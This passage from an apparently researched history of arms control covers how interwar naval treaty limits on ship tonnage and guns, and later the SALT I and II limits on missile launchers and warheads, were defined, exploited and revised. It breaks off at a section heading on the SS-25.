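The treaty capped each navy's total battleship tonnage but not its total cruiser tonnage. A navy that built a battleship of 30,000 tons instead of 35,000 could put the remaining 5,000 tons toward another ship. A navy that built a cruiser of 7,000 tons instead of 10,000 saved money but gained no extra allowance, and its ship might meet a rival's with bigger guns. Navies therefore normally built cruisers to the treaty maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

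*Treaty Cruisers* argues that the negotiators unwittingly created a new type of cruiser that war experience did not justify, at least for European navies. Before 1921, navies had been building fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, which suited both attacking and defending merchant ships. Americans felt they needed the new ships because these were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because others had them.

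The article considered the treaty cruiser an awkward compromise. It was too weak to fight in a line of battleships and slower than many of the light cruisers it was meant to catch, and a 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as fast as its 8-inch guns. Because of it, new aircraft carriers needed heavier guns or more speed to survive, and destroyers grew. The article expected some battleships to give way to a smaller, faster type that could hunt treaty cruisers. The treaty cruiser's one merit, according to the article, was that it used up tonnage that navies might otherwise have put into commerce raiders.

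Several contemporaries thought the limit was working against its own purpose. When the Americans introduced a bill for ten more cruisers in 1927, a British member of parliament predicted that Britain's planned 73 would become 83 in reply and "the whole process will begin again". He said the Washington Conference was "really defeating itself", in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Civil Services and Revenue Departments*. Krepon later reached a similar judgement, holding that the treaty shifted competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, which makes it a case of substitution.

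The ceiling was probably not the only reason that cruisers grew. The British already had ships of nearly this size, and History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* notes that the US Navy wanted its post-war cruisers to outclass them and to have the range for a war with Japan. Still, American designers in the early 1920s sketched ships of 5,000 to 10,000 tons, with 5-, 6- or 8-inch guns. Some cruisers would have been large without a treaty, and the limit better explains why navies with such different needs settled on the same size and gun.

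### The 3,000-ton allowance

The parties expected to keep old battleships for many years, so they allowed some rebuilding. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship it kept, but only to protect it from air and submarine attack. It could thicken the deck against bombs or fit a bulge, an extra layer of hull below the waterline that sets off a torpedo farther from the ship's vital parts. With a few exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship, it could not alter the side armour or the number, calibre or mounting of the main guns.

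The restriction by purpose was weaker than it looked, because thicker deck armour that protected a ship from bombs also protected it from long-range shells, which come down steeply and hit the deck. Naval Gazing suggests that the delegates had not realised this. Governments also disagreed about whether the ban on altering gun mountings covered changes that let guns tilt higher and so fire farther. The United States at first thought that it did, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not.

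The boldest use of the allowance involved *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers that the Americans converted into carriers. The treaty let each party convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) point out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that conversion was attractive because the parties had little battleship tonnage to spare but had almost all of their carrier tonnage left.

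A preliminary plan from 1922, the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008), gives the converted ship a normal displacement (with a typical load on board) of 38,830 tons. By the treaty's definition, it displaced exactly 33,000 tons. The Navy then found it could not build an effective carrier within that figure, so it claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for both ships. According to Naval Gazing, they were officially listed at 33,000 tons, with a note, for almost their whole careers, although the true figure was 36,000.

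The wording partly supports this claim, since the clause covers aircraft carriers as well as capital ships. But it deals with rebuilding "retained" ships and adding protection to "existing tonnage", and the Americans were still building these two ships. It is hard to see how a ship that its owner was about to scrap could count as retained. The US Navy was also combining two exceptions, adding an allowance meant for old ships to a ceiling already 6,000 tons above the normal one.

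Counting the two ships below their true weight also left more tonnage for other carriers. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, they counted for 66,000 tons of the American total, which left 69,000 for new carriers. At their true weight they would have used 72,000 and left 63,000. The 6,000-ton difference was two fifths of the weight of *Ranger*, the first American ship designed from the start as a carrier.

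### Germany's Deutschland class

Germany took no part in the Washington conference because the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had already limited its navy. Versailles allowed it to replace its old battleships with ships of no more than 10,000 tons. According to *The Deutschland Class "Pocket Battleships"*, a page by a naval enthusiast, the Allies meant this limit to leave Germany with coastal defence ships for the Baltic and the nearer parts of the North Sea. Some German officers wanted a slow, well-armoured ship with 12-inch guns, and others wanted a cruiser with 8-inch guns. The navy chose a fast, lightly armoured ship that could attack merchant shipping far from home.

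The first of these, known during construction as *Ersatz Preussen* ("replacement for the *Preussen*") and renamed *Deutschland* at its launch in 1931, carried six 11-inch guns. It could steam 10,000 miles at 20 knots and reach 26 knots, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *The German Navy* (1931). Newspapers called such ships "pocket battleships". The Washington definitions made a 10,000-ton ship with 11-inch guns a capital ship because its guns exceeded 8 inches, so a signatory could build one only by giving up battleship tonnage. This rule did not apply to Germany, and its engineers could put the weight they saved into guns.

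The U.S. Naval Institute's 1929 analysis attributed the design's heavier guns and armour chiefly to its lower speed. Its engines had half the power of those in a fast 10,000-ton cruiser, which saved 1,000 tons. The engines were light for diesels, at a reported 17 pounds per horsepower, which the analysis attributed to aluminium and perhaps magnesium alloys. With their auxiliary machinery they weighed about 34 pounds per horsepower, much the same as the steam plant in American light cruisers. Their advantage was fuel economy. They burned about 0.45 pounds of oil per horsepower each hour, against 0.8 for the American ships, so each ton of oil went about 1.8 times as far. The analysis expressed doubt that they would be as reliable as steam turbines.

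He also doubted reports that the hull was entirely welded. Brown puts the welded share of these ships at about 90 per cent. Contemporary estimates of the weight the Germans saved vary a good deal. An American trade journal in the Great Lakes Art Database credited welding, alloy steels and lighter engines together with 550 tons, while a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers credited the engines alone with about 500. Even with these savings, Brown records that the ships came out 1,700 tons over the limit.

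The Germans also gained from how displacement was measured. The Otago Daily Times' *Poison-Gas Battleship* (1929) reported that the Versailles limit had meant normal displacement, which includes some fuel and stores, but that the German designers used the Washington standard, which excludes all fuel. The claim is plausible because Versailles predates the Washington definition by almost three years. The *Suffolk* figures suggest that the change allowed a ship of this size somewhat more than 1,000 extra tons. The newspaper calculated that the German ship would weigh nearly 13,000 tons when fuelled and equipped for sea.

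Other navies disagreed about how much the ship mattered. The 1929 analysis advised the great powers to adopt the German methods but not the ship, which would cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser. They already had battleships with far heavier guns, a few of them nearly as fast. France, which was closer to Germany, reacted more strongly. The Evening Star's *Succeeds Preussen* (December 1931) reported that France was insisting on two capital ships of 23,000 tons with 12-inch guns, with the declared aim of outweighing the German programme.

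The newspaper thought these events supported Viscount Cecil, a British advocate of disarmament who wanted agreements to limit government spending on arms. Germany had used expensive alloys and new engines to get more capability from each ton. A tonnage limit did nothing to discourage this, while a spending limit would have included the extra expense. A spending limit would also have required governments to open their accounts to one another and agree on how to compare the costs of ships built in different countries, such as Germany and France.

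## How the naval limits were revised and abandoned, 1930–1938

The Washington negotiators expected technology to overtake some of their figures. Article XXI of the 1922 treaty, reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, required the United States to call a conference eight years after the treaty took effect, to consider changes "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". The delegates at St Petersburg in 1868 had set no date for revision and left it to whichever state might propose it. The Washington treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so its review was due in August 1931.

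The five powers met early and combined the review with a harder negotiation over cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose total tonnage the 1922 treaty had left unlimited. A 1927 conference in Geneva had failed to agree on limits for these ships. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), the Americans proposed a cruiser limit of around 250,000 tons, but Britain still wanted 70 cruisers, which would have required at least twice that tonnage. In October 1929 the British Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, invited France, Italy and Japan to a conference in London the following January. His note, as reported in a New Zealand newspaper at the time (Papers Past, *Naval Reduction Conference*), put cruisers, destroyers and submarines on the agenda along with the Article XXI review.

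The review did not change the limits on the size of individual battleships. Britain had proposed at Geneva to lower the ceiling from 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns to 28,500 tons and 13.5-inch guns, a calibre that only the British used. In London it proposed 25,000 tons and 12-inch guns, but the Americans refused because they thought such ships inadequate for a war in the Pacific. The governments instead agreed to start no replacement battleships before the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. They also agreed to dispose of enough old ships to leave the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine. Britain tried again to lower the ceiling in 1935 and failed. No government proposed a figure below 35,000 tons that the others would accept, which fits Schelling's account of why parties stay at an established number.

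### Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons

The main technical correction concerned aircraft carriers. In 1922 the parties had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built to carry aircraft, so a smaller ship with a flight deck did not legally count as one. Japan could therefore build any number of small carriers on top of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance.

Japan's navy designed *Ryujo* for this purpose. History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* describes the original plan as an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, an example of boundary building. The navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be effective and added a second hangar, which raised the capacity to 48 aircraft, 37 of them operational, without enlarging the hull.

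*Ryujo* was still on the building slip when the treaty signed in London on 22 April 1930 redefined a carrier, in Article 3, as any warship designed exclusively to carry and fly aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). *Ryujo* now counted in full, so Japan lost the benefit that had justified such a small hull.

*Ryujo* entered service in May 1933 and proved unstable, because its designers had tried to stay under the 10,000-ton line with a ship that could not safely carry what the navy wanted to put on it. After a year the navy removed two of its main guns and fitted larger bulges and more ballast, and in 1936 it added another deck forward. By then the ship weighed 10,600 tons, so it would have counted even under the old definition.

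Because the new definition included the word "exclusive", a cruiser with both guns and a flight deck did not count as a carrier. The parties had anticipated such ships, so they let each navy fit flight decks to no more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage and banned them on existing battleships. In the next treaty, in 1936, they replaced "exclusive" with "primarily" and lowered the maximum size of a carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000.

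### Cruisers with fifteen guns

In London the United States, Britain and Japan also set totals for smaller warships and divided cruisers into two classes by gun size, with the dividing line at 6.1 inches.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
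| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

France and Italy refused to join this part of the treaty.

The Americans could give up any of their last three heavy cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in its place. At that rate, giving up all three would make the American and British cruiser totals equal. Britain's two cruiser allowances add up to 339,000 tons, while fifteen American heavy cruisers and the American light cruiser allowance add up to 293,500. The difference is 45,500 tons, and a third of that is 15,166. A U.S. State Department telegram from 1929 shows that the Americans had thought it essential to agree on the principles of a "yardstick" for comparing navies, but the negotiators seem to have chosen this rate to equalize the totals, not to estimate what an 8-inch gun was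 worth.

The parties had limited the calibre of a light cruiser's guns but not their number, and the ship could weigh up to 10,000 tons. Japan had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, so its navy planned light cruisers that could fight heavy ones. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, the navy calculated that it could lawfully build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936, and divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The first four became the Mogami class. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, and the armour over its magazines was meant to stop 8-inch shells.

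If the weight of a shell rises with the cube of its calibre, fifteen 6.1-inch shells weigh roughly as much as six or seven 8-inch shells. If its guns fired twice as fast as 8-inch guns, the ship could match about thirteen of them in weight of shells fired per minute. Its shells would still have had less range and less power to pierce armour.

The Japanese navy intended the smaller guns to be temporary. It had the ships designed so that twin 8-inch turrets could quickly replace the triple ones, and it made the exchange in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, giving each ship ten 8-inch guns. Meanwhile, the US Navy had answered with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

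In 1936 the remaining parties responded to both designs by capping new light cruisers at 8,000 tons and forbidding new heavy ones until 1943. These limits came too late to affect cruisers already built or begun, and they did not bind Japan, which did not sign. Any signatory that thought another country's cruiser building threatened its security could also go back to 10,000 tons by notifying the others and giving its reasons.

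The 1930 treaty also exempted warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built a class of heavily armed torpedo boats just below that weight. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in March 1934 because it was not stable enough. The accident led the Japanese navy to lower the superstructures of the unfinished Mogami-class cruisers and remove their aircraft hangars.

### The treaty of 1936

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the 1922 treaty, so the treaty would end on 31 December 1936, the same day as most of the 1930 treaty. When the powers met again in London in December 1935, the Japanese delegates proposed abolishing battleships and carriers as offensive weapons and giving Japan equality in smaller types of ship. The others refused, and the Japanese withdrew.

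On 25 March 1936, the United States, France and Britain, with most of the British dominions and India, signed a new treaty that gave up limits on total tonnage and kept only limits on individual ships (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, an Oxford thesis based on government archives in both countries, Hall (1982) considers these limits rules of gentlemanly conduct for a naval race that the parties could no longer prevent.

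Two limits together barred the parties from starting any new gun-armed warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons until 1943, except to replace cruisers lost by accident. A new cruiser could weigh no more than 8,000 tons, and a new capital ship had to weigh at least 17,500 tons and carry main guns of at least 10 inches. As an exception to the capital ship minimum, ships of 8,000 tons or less could carry heavy guns, but those guns also had to be at least 10 inches.

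The earlier treaties separated cruisers from capital ships with a single line at 10,000 tons. Once the parties dropped the limits on total tonnage, a navy could have built a 12,000-ton cruiser and called it a small battleship. Naval Gazing gives this as the reason for the 17,500-ton minimum for capital ships. The gap between 8,000 and 17,500 tons also ruled out copies of Germany's *Deutschland*, which had 11-inch guns on a declared 10,000 tons. Designers would still have had strong reason to build cruisers of exactly 8,000 tons. But a navy could no longer build a slightly larger cruiser by calling it a capital ship, because the smallest permitted capital ship was more than twice that size.

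The parties also agreed to report new warships. Under the 1930 treaty, a government had to report a new cruiser, destroyer or submarine within a month after laying its keel. Under the 1936 treaty, it had to report a ship's details, including dimensions, speed, horsepower, fuel type and guns, at least four months before laying the keel. If it made an important change during that time, the four months began again.

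The dimensions gave the other navies a way to check the tonnage. Suppose a government declares a cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, floating 20 feet deep. A box of that size holds 720,000 cubic feet and would displace about 20,600 tons, since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh a ton. If the hull fills half the box, the ship weighs about 10,300 tons. To pass it off as an 8,000-ton ship, the government would have to declare that it floated only about 15.5 feet deep. Foreign officers could check the waterline when the ship visited a port, but its owner could blame the extra depth on fuel, which standard displacement leaves out. The parties arranged no inspections that could have settled the matter.

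The parties set the limit on gun calibre at 14 inches, but it would automatically return to 16 if any signatory of the 1922 treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. Britain had asked for the reduction because it doubted that anyone could build a balanced 35,000-ton battleship with 16-inch guns and the speed that navies now wanted. Japan did not agree to the lower figure, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

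The parties scheduled another technical review for late 1940, by which time Britain had been at war for a year. Britain was to consult the others on whether, given "the experience gained in the interval" in designing capital ships, they could reduce the size of the ships or their guns.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Article 21 of the 1930 treaty was its escalator clause. If a party judged that building by a country outside the three-power limits affected its security, it could raise its own tonnage after telling the others by how much and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. Britain was the most exposed, because France and Italy were free to build. Hall found that Britain did not use the clause against them because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan. In the treaty's last year, the three governments corresponded about using Article 21 and other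 provisions to keep ships in excess of their totals, according to the documents listed in the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty slowed the process down. If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, a party that wanted to respond by departing from them had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed. The parties then had three months to consult and try to keep the departure as small as possible. After that, each was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

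The treaty came into force on 29 July 1937, and the parties changed its main limit eleven months later. On 30 June 1938 Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that Britain, France and the United States had raised the battleship ceiling from 35,000 tons to 45,000 after three months of talks under Article 25. He said Britain had wanted a lower limit, but 45,000 tons was "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" (Hansard, 1938). Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. It also told the other naval powers that it did not for the present intend to build above 40,000 tons, and hoped the European powers would do the same.

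The consultation probably kept the increase smaller, since each party could otherwise have chosen its own figure. The new ceiling was still well below the size of the ships that had prompted it. Japan had secretly begun two Yamato-class battleships, which weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The country was no longer bound by any limit, so even a truthful declaration of their size would not have revealed a breach.

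### False declarations

Some governments that were bound by the limits broke them and reported false weights.

| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 8,500 | 9,500 as designed in 1931 |
| Nachi and Atago classes (Japan) | 10,000 | reportedly about 13,000 |
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | more than 11,000 |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | more than 41,000 |

Unlike these overruns, the workarounds would have been lawful even if every other party had known all about them. The Americans could have read the complete plans for *Ryujo*'s original design, *Mogami*'s fifteen guns and even the provision for larger turrets without finding a breach. Full disclosure would have shown the 8,500-ton rating to be false, because the Japanese navy knew in 1931 that the design weighed 1,000 tons more.

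The false figure for *Mogami* also let Japan build a heavier design and still fit the cruisers it planned into its tonnage allowance. At 8,500 tons each, the four ships used 34,000 tons of that allowance. At 9,500 tons they would have used 38,000, and at the 11,200 tons that the last two reached after the navy strengthened them, 44,800. The last total would have left no room for either of the two additional cruisers of this type that Japan had planned. The 11,200-ton figure is weaker evidence of bad faith than the 9,500-ton figure, because much of the added weight came from repairs to the cracked hulls and from new bulges.

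After June 1938, Germany had little reason to keep hiding *Bismarck*'s weight, since the ship would have fitted under the new 45,000-ton limit. But Germany had laid down the ship two years earlier, after promising Britain to observe the 35,000-ton limit.

Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of a history of the period says all the naval powers bent the rules to some degree. The Lexington and Saratoga conversions were among the milder cases, because the Americans relied on a stretched reading of a published clause. Naval Gazing accepts that Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively, but argues that the limits still restrained them. A navy that had to pass a ship off as a 10,000-ton cruiser might build it at 12,000 tons, but it could hardly build it at 20,000 with 10-inch guns. The figures in the table support this. The largest excess is about 30 per cent, whereas Japan, once free of the limits,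 built battleships at more than one and a half times the old ceiling.

### Why the limits ended

Japan's own explanations are the strongest evidence that its departure ended the system. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American embassy in Tokyo, reports that in September 1934 the Japanese foreign minister said he wanted the 1922 treaty to expire but hoped for some limit on the size of future ships. Two months later Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, called for a "common upper limit" for all navies in a speech reported in Papers Past's *No Ratios*. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the message accompanying the notice of termination, he again asked for an end to the ratio system. Japan objected to having a smaller allowance than the United States and Britain, and did not complain that technology had made the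 tonnage figures meaningless.

Japan's stated reasons may have been partly self-serving, since its navy also gained from freedom to build. Its programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the restrictions ended. But Japanese resentment of the ratio was real and long-standing. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, describes how, on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, the senior naval officer Katō Kanji shouted that war with America had begun. According to Hall, the 1930 treaty then set off a constitutional crisis in Tokyo, ended the civilian government's control over the navy and helped to bring a militarist cabinet to power in 1932.

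Costlow argues mainly that the treaties hurt the countries that kept them. Like Krepon, he holds that competition moved into cruisers, and he adds that Japan designed its cruisers as substitutes for battleships. The US Congress was slow to pay for new ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. In September 1941 the Japanese government concluded that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave it a reason to attack soon. In his view, the treaties began a period of weakness, and later hopes of renewing them prolonged it.

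Hall's research supports part of this. He found that the British Treasury used the prospect of each conference to argue against building, and that neither Britain nor the United States reached its limits for smaller warships until the very end. The second finding also weakens the charge, since a limit cannot hold back a navy that is well below it. Defenders answer that governments short of money would not have built much more without a treaty. Naval Gazing adds that the agreed totals gave admirals a target to take to their governments, which may have protected navies from deeper cuts. Hall thinks nobody can say how large the fleets would otherwise have been. He notes that the failure at Geneva in 1927 had brought Britain and the United States close to a cruiser race, which the 1930 treaty averted.

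Other favourable accounts stress the same relationship. *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), published by the U.S. Naval Institute, used the interwar treaties to argue for limits with the Soviet Union. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his study of the five fleets, the naval historian John Jordan does not think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any party.

Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) reappraised American arms control theory and practice through the three conferences. Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) distinguished agreements that combine limits on forces with a settlement of political disputes from those that set only technical limits, and argued that arms control can do more than regulate the military balance. The 1922 treaty was of the combined kind, because the parties also froze their Pacific bases and signed separate agreements about China and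 the region. The 1936 treaty contained only technical limits. The 1922 ceiling on battleships lasted fourteen years, and the 1936 one less than a year. But two cases cannot establish that political settlements make limits last longer, and the 1936 treaty was also in force in a far more hostile world, without Japan.

Technology had a smaller part in the collapse than the workarounds might suggest. Hall judges that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, and that no other peacetime period of that length in the previous century had seen so little change. He attributes this partly to the limits on size and partly to tight budgets and the small number of orders. The parties also amended the definitions that engineers had exploited, although this took eight years for small carriers and six for large light cruisers.

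The more important advances, among which Hall names aviation, radar and methods of hunting submarines, took place where no naval limit applied. In December 1941 land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya. Britain had been allowed to keep *Repulse* under the 1922 treaty. The parties had spent sixteen years negotiating over the tonnage and guns of such ships but had never limited the number, range or bomb load of land-based aircraft.

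## Counting missile launchers and warheads, 1972–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement, usually called SALT I, on the same day as the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The SALT I negotiators counted launchers, meaning underground silos for land-based missiles and tubes for missiles on submarines, whereas the naval powers of 1922 had limited the weight and guns of individual ships.

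### Why SALT I froze launchers

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), known as SALT I, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. The Americans had 656 at the time and the Soviets 740, counting those under construction, and each could add more only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The agreement was to last five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller one. It did not cover bombers.

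The negotiators chose to limit launchers largely because each side could check the other's. The Soviet government had long objected to inspectors on its territory, as Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, recounts in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington research institute. Each side therefore relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other ways of watching from outside, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide anything. Satellite images took the place of people on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

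A silo takes months to dig and a missile submarine takes years to build, so analysts could count both in satellite photographs. But warheads sit under a cover at the tip of a missile inside a closed silo, so the photographs could not show how many each missile carried.

The freeze also appealed to the Americans in the short term. The number of Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to the history *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the United States had no plans to build more launchers. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), present the agreement as a way to stop the Soviet lead in launchers from growing large enough to threaten the American lead in warheads.

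Even silos caused disputes. Critics alleged that the Soviet Union had broken the freeze by building special-purpose silos, also described as launch control facilities. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reviewed this and other complaints, and warned that American reliance on legalistic defences could be self-defeating if it ignored the political setting of the talks.

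### Three warheads in one silo

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a separate target. The United States was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles when it signed SALT I. Its new land-based missile, the Minuteman III, carried three warheads, and the agreement allowed "modernization and replacement" of missiles in existing silos.

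The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead. It then put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 of them, raising the total from 1,054 warheads to (504 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,154. A satellite would still have counted 1,054 launchers. The 1972 briefing notes had predicted a rise from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100.

The Soviet Union followed the United States in deploying MIRVed missiles. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the figures the two governments exchanged for SALT II, the next agreement. The Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based launchers in both November 1978 and June 1979, but the number holding MIRVed missiles rose from 576 to 608. If each of the 32 converted launchers went from one warhead to six, the Soviet Union added 160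 warheads in seven months without adding a launcher.

MIRVs also reduced the number of launchers needed for a surprise attack. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would need 2,108 single-warhead missiles, more than either side had on land, but only 211 missiles carrying ten warheads each. Two countries with equal numbers of MIRVed missiles in silos might therefore each be able to destroy the other's missiles by striking first with only part of its own force.

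The American delegation understood this danger. In May 1972 it said the next talks should reduce threats to "the survivability of our respective strategic retaliatory forces", and that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty.

Both governments knew about MIRVs and left them out, so engineers did not outwit the negotiators as Japan's designers had with small aircraft carriers. The Americans could accept fewer launchers partly because they expected to have more warheads. That advantage was temporary, because the larger Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads than the American ones. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* concludes that both sides were so cautious that the limits on offensive arms could not keep up with the technology they prioritized.

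### The dispute over heavy missiles

American officials worried most about the SS-9, the largest and most powerful Soviet missile in 1972, according to an account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). They were concerned about throw-weight, the mass a missile can deliver, because more throw-weight allows a missile to carry more or larger warheads. SALT I therefore prohibited both countries from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones.

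The parties did not agree on what "heavy" meant. They agreed instead not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of silos, which they understood to allow increases of up to 10 to 15 per cent. On the day of signature, the American delegation said it regretted the lack of a definition and would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition, and one party's statement does not bind the other.

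The Soviet Union then put a new missile, the SS-19, into silos that had held the much smaller SS-11. The SS-19 carried up to six warheads and had more than three times the throw-weight of the SS-11. Its deployment went against the American statement but complied with the limit both parties had accepted.

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume rises with the square of its diameter. If builders increase the diameter by 15 per cent and leave the depth alone, the volume rises by 32 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). Increasing the depth by 15 per cent as well brings the total increase to 52 per cent.

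A missile can also grow by a larger percentage than its silo. For example, a hypothetical silo 3 metres wide could hold a missile 2 metres wide, with 50 centimetres of clearance on each side. If the builders widened the silo by 15 per cent to 3.45 metres and reduced the clearance to 35 centimetres, it could hold a missile 2.75 metres wide. At the same length, the new missile would have 89 per cent more volume. Better engines and lighter structures can raise throw-weight further without a change in size.

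A November 1975 draft text of SALT II from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed the definition of a heavy missile as unresolved. The negotiators eventually defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. The treaty's notes identify that light ICBM as the SS-19.

The new definition therefore set the line exactly at the missile that had caused the dispute, though it could still stop a further increase. The British had secured a similar result in 1922, when the 10,000-ton cruiser limit accommodated their newest ships. SALT II also closed the gap in the silo rule by capping growth in volume at 32 per cent, the increase that a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone would produce.

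### What SALT II added

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, which would fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, it set three lower limits on weapons that could deliver several warheads. The table compares the limits with the forces the two sides declared on the day they signed.

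| | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The overall ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. The lower ceilings left both countries room to grow. The Soviet Union could have converted another 212 land-based launchers to MIRVs and the United States another 270.

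Neither side could see which of the other's silos held MIRVed missiles, so the parties adopted a counting rule based on missile tests. Each side could track the other's test flights and see whether a missile released several warheads towards separate targets. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even those carrying a single warhead. Likewise, if one launcher of a type had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted, except those for testing and training. The parties also agreed to count every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, under the MIRV ceilings.

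The rule deliberately overcounted MIRVed missiles. A country that put single warheads on some missiles of a MIRVed type gained nothing under the ceilings, but the other side did not have to look inside its silos to check the count.

SALT II also limited the number of warheads per missile, which SALT I did not. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than the highest number it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979.

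| ICBM type | Most warheads tested |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III (United States) | 7 |
| SS-17 (Soviet Union) | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet Union) | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet Union) | 10 |

The United States had never deployed the Minuteman III with more than three warheads, and it promised not to exceed three during the treaty's term. The treaty limited submarine missiles to fourteen warheads each.

The drafters foresaw several ways of evading these caps. A country might test a missile with six warheads but have it simulate releasing ten, to learn how to deliver ten. The parties therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres, whether or not a warhead was released. A country might also make its warheads lighter, leaving spare throw-weight to add more later, so SALT II barred MIRVed ICBMs of existing types from carrying any warhead lighter than the lightest already tested on that type.

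These rules depended on watching tests, so each side had to keep its tests observable. During test flights, missiles send measurements to the ground by radio. The treaty let each side encrypt these signals unless doing so would impede verification, but the parties could disagree about when it would.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of the two main issues that held up the talks was the status of a new Soviet bomber, known in the West as Backfire. The Americans wanted it under the ceiling, but the Soviets called it a medium-range aircraft. Brezhnev eventually promised Carter in writing not to give the bomber the ability to reach the United States, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. The bomber stayed outside the ceiling, and the United States declared the promise essential to the treaty.

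The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter and then Ronald Reagan still agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### The SS-25 and the 5 per cent test

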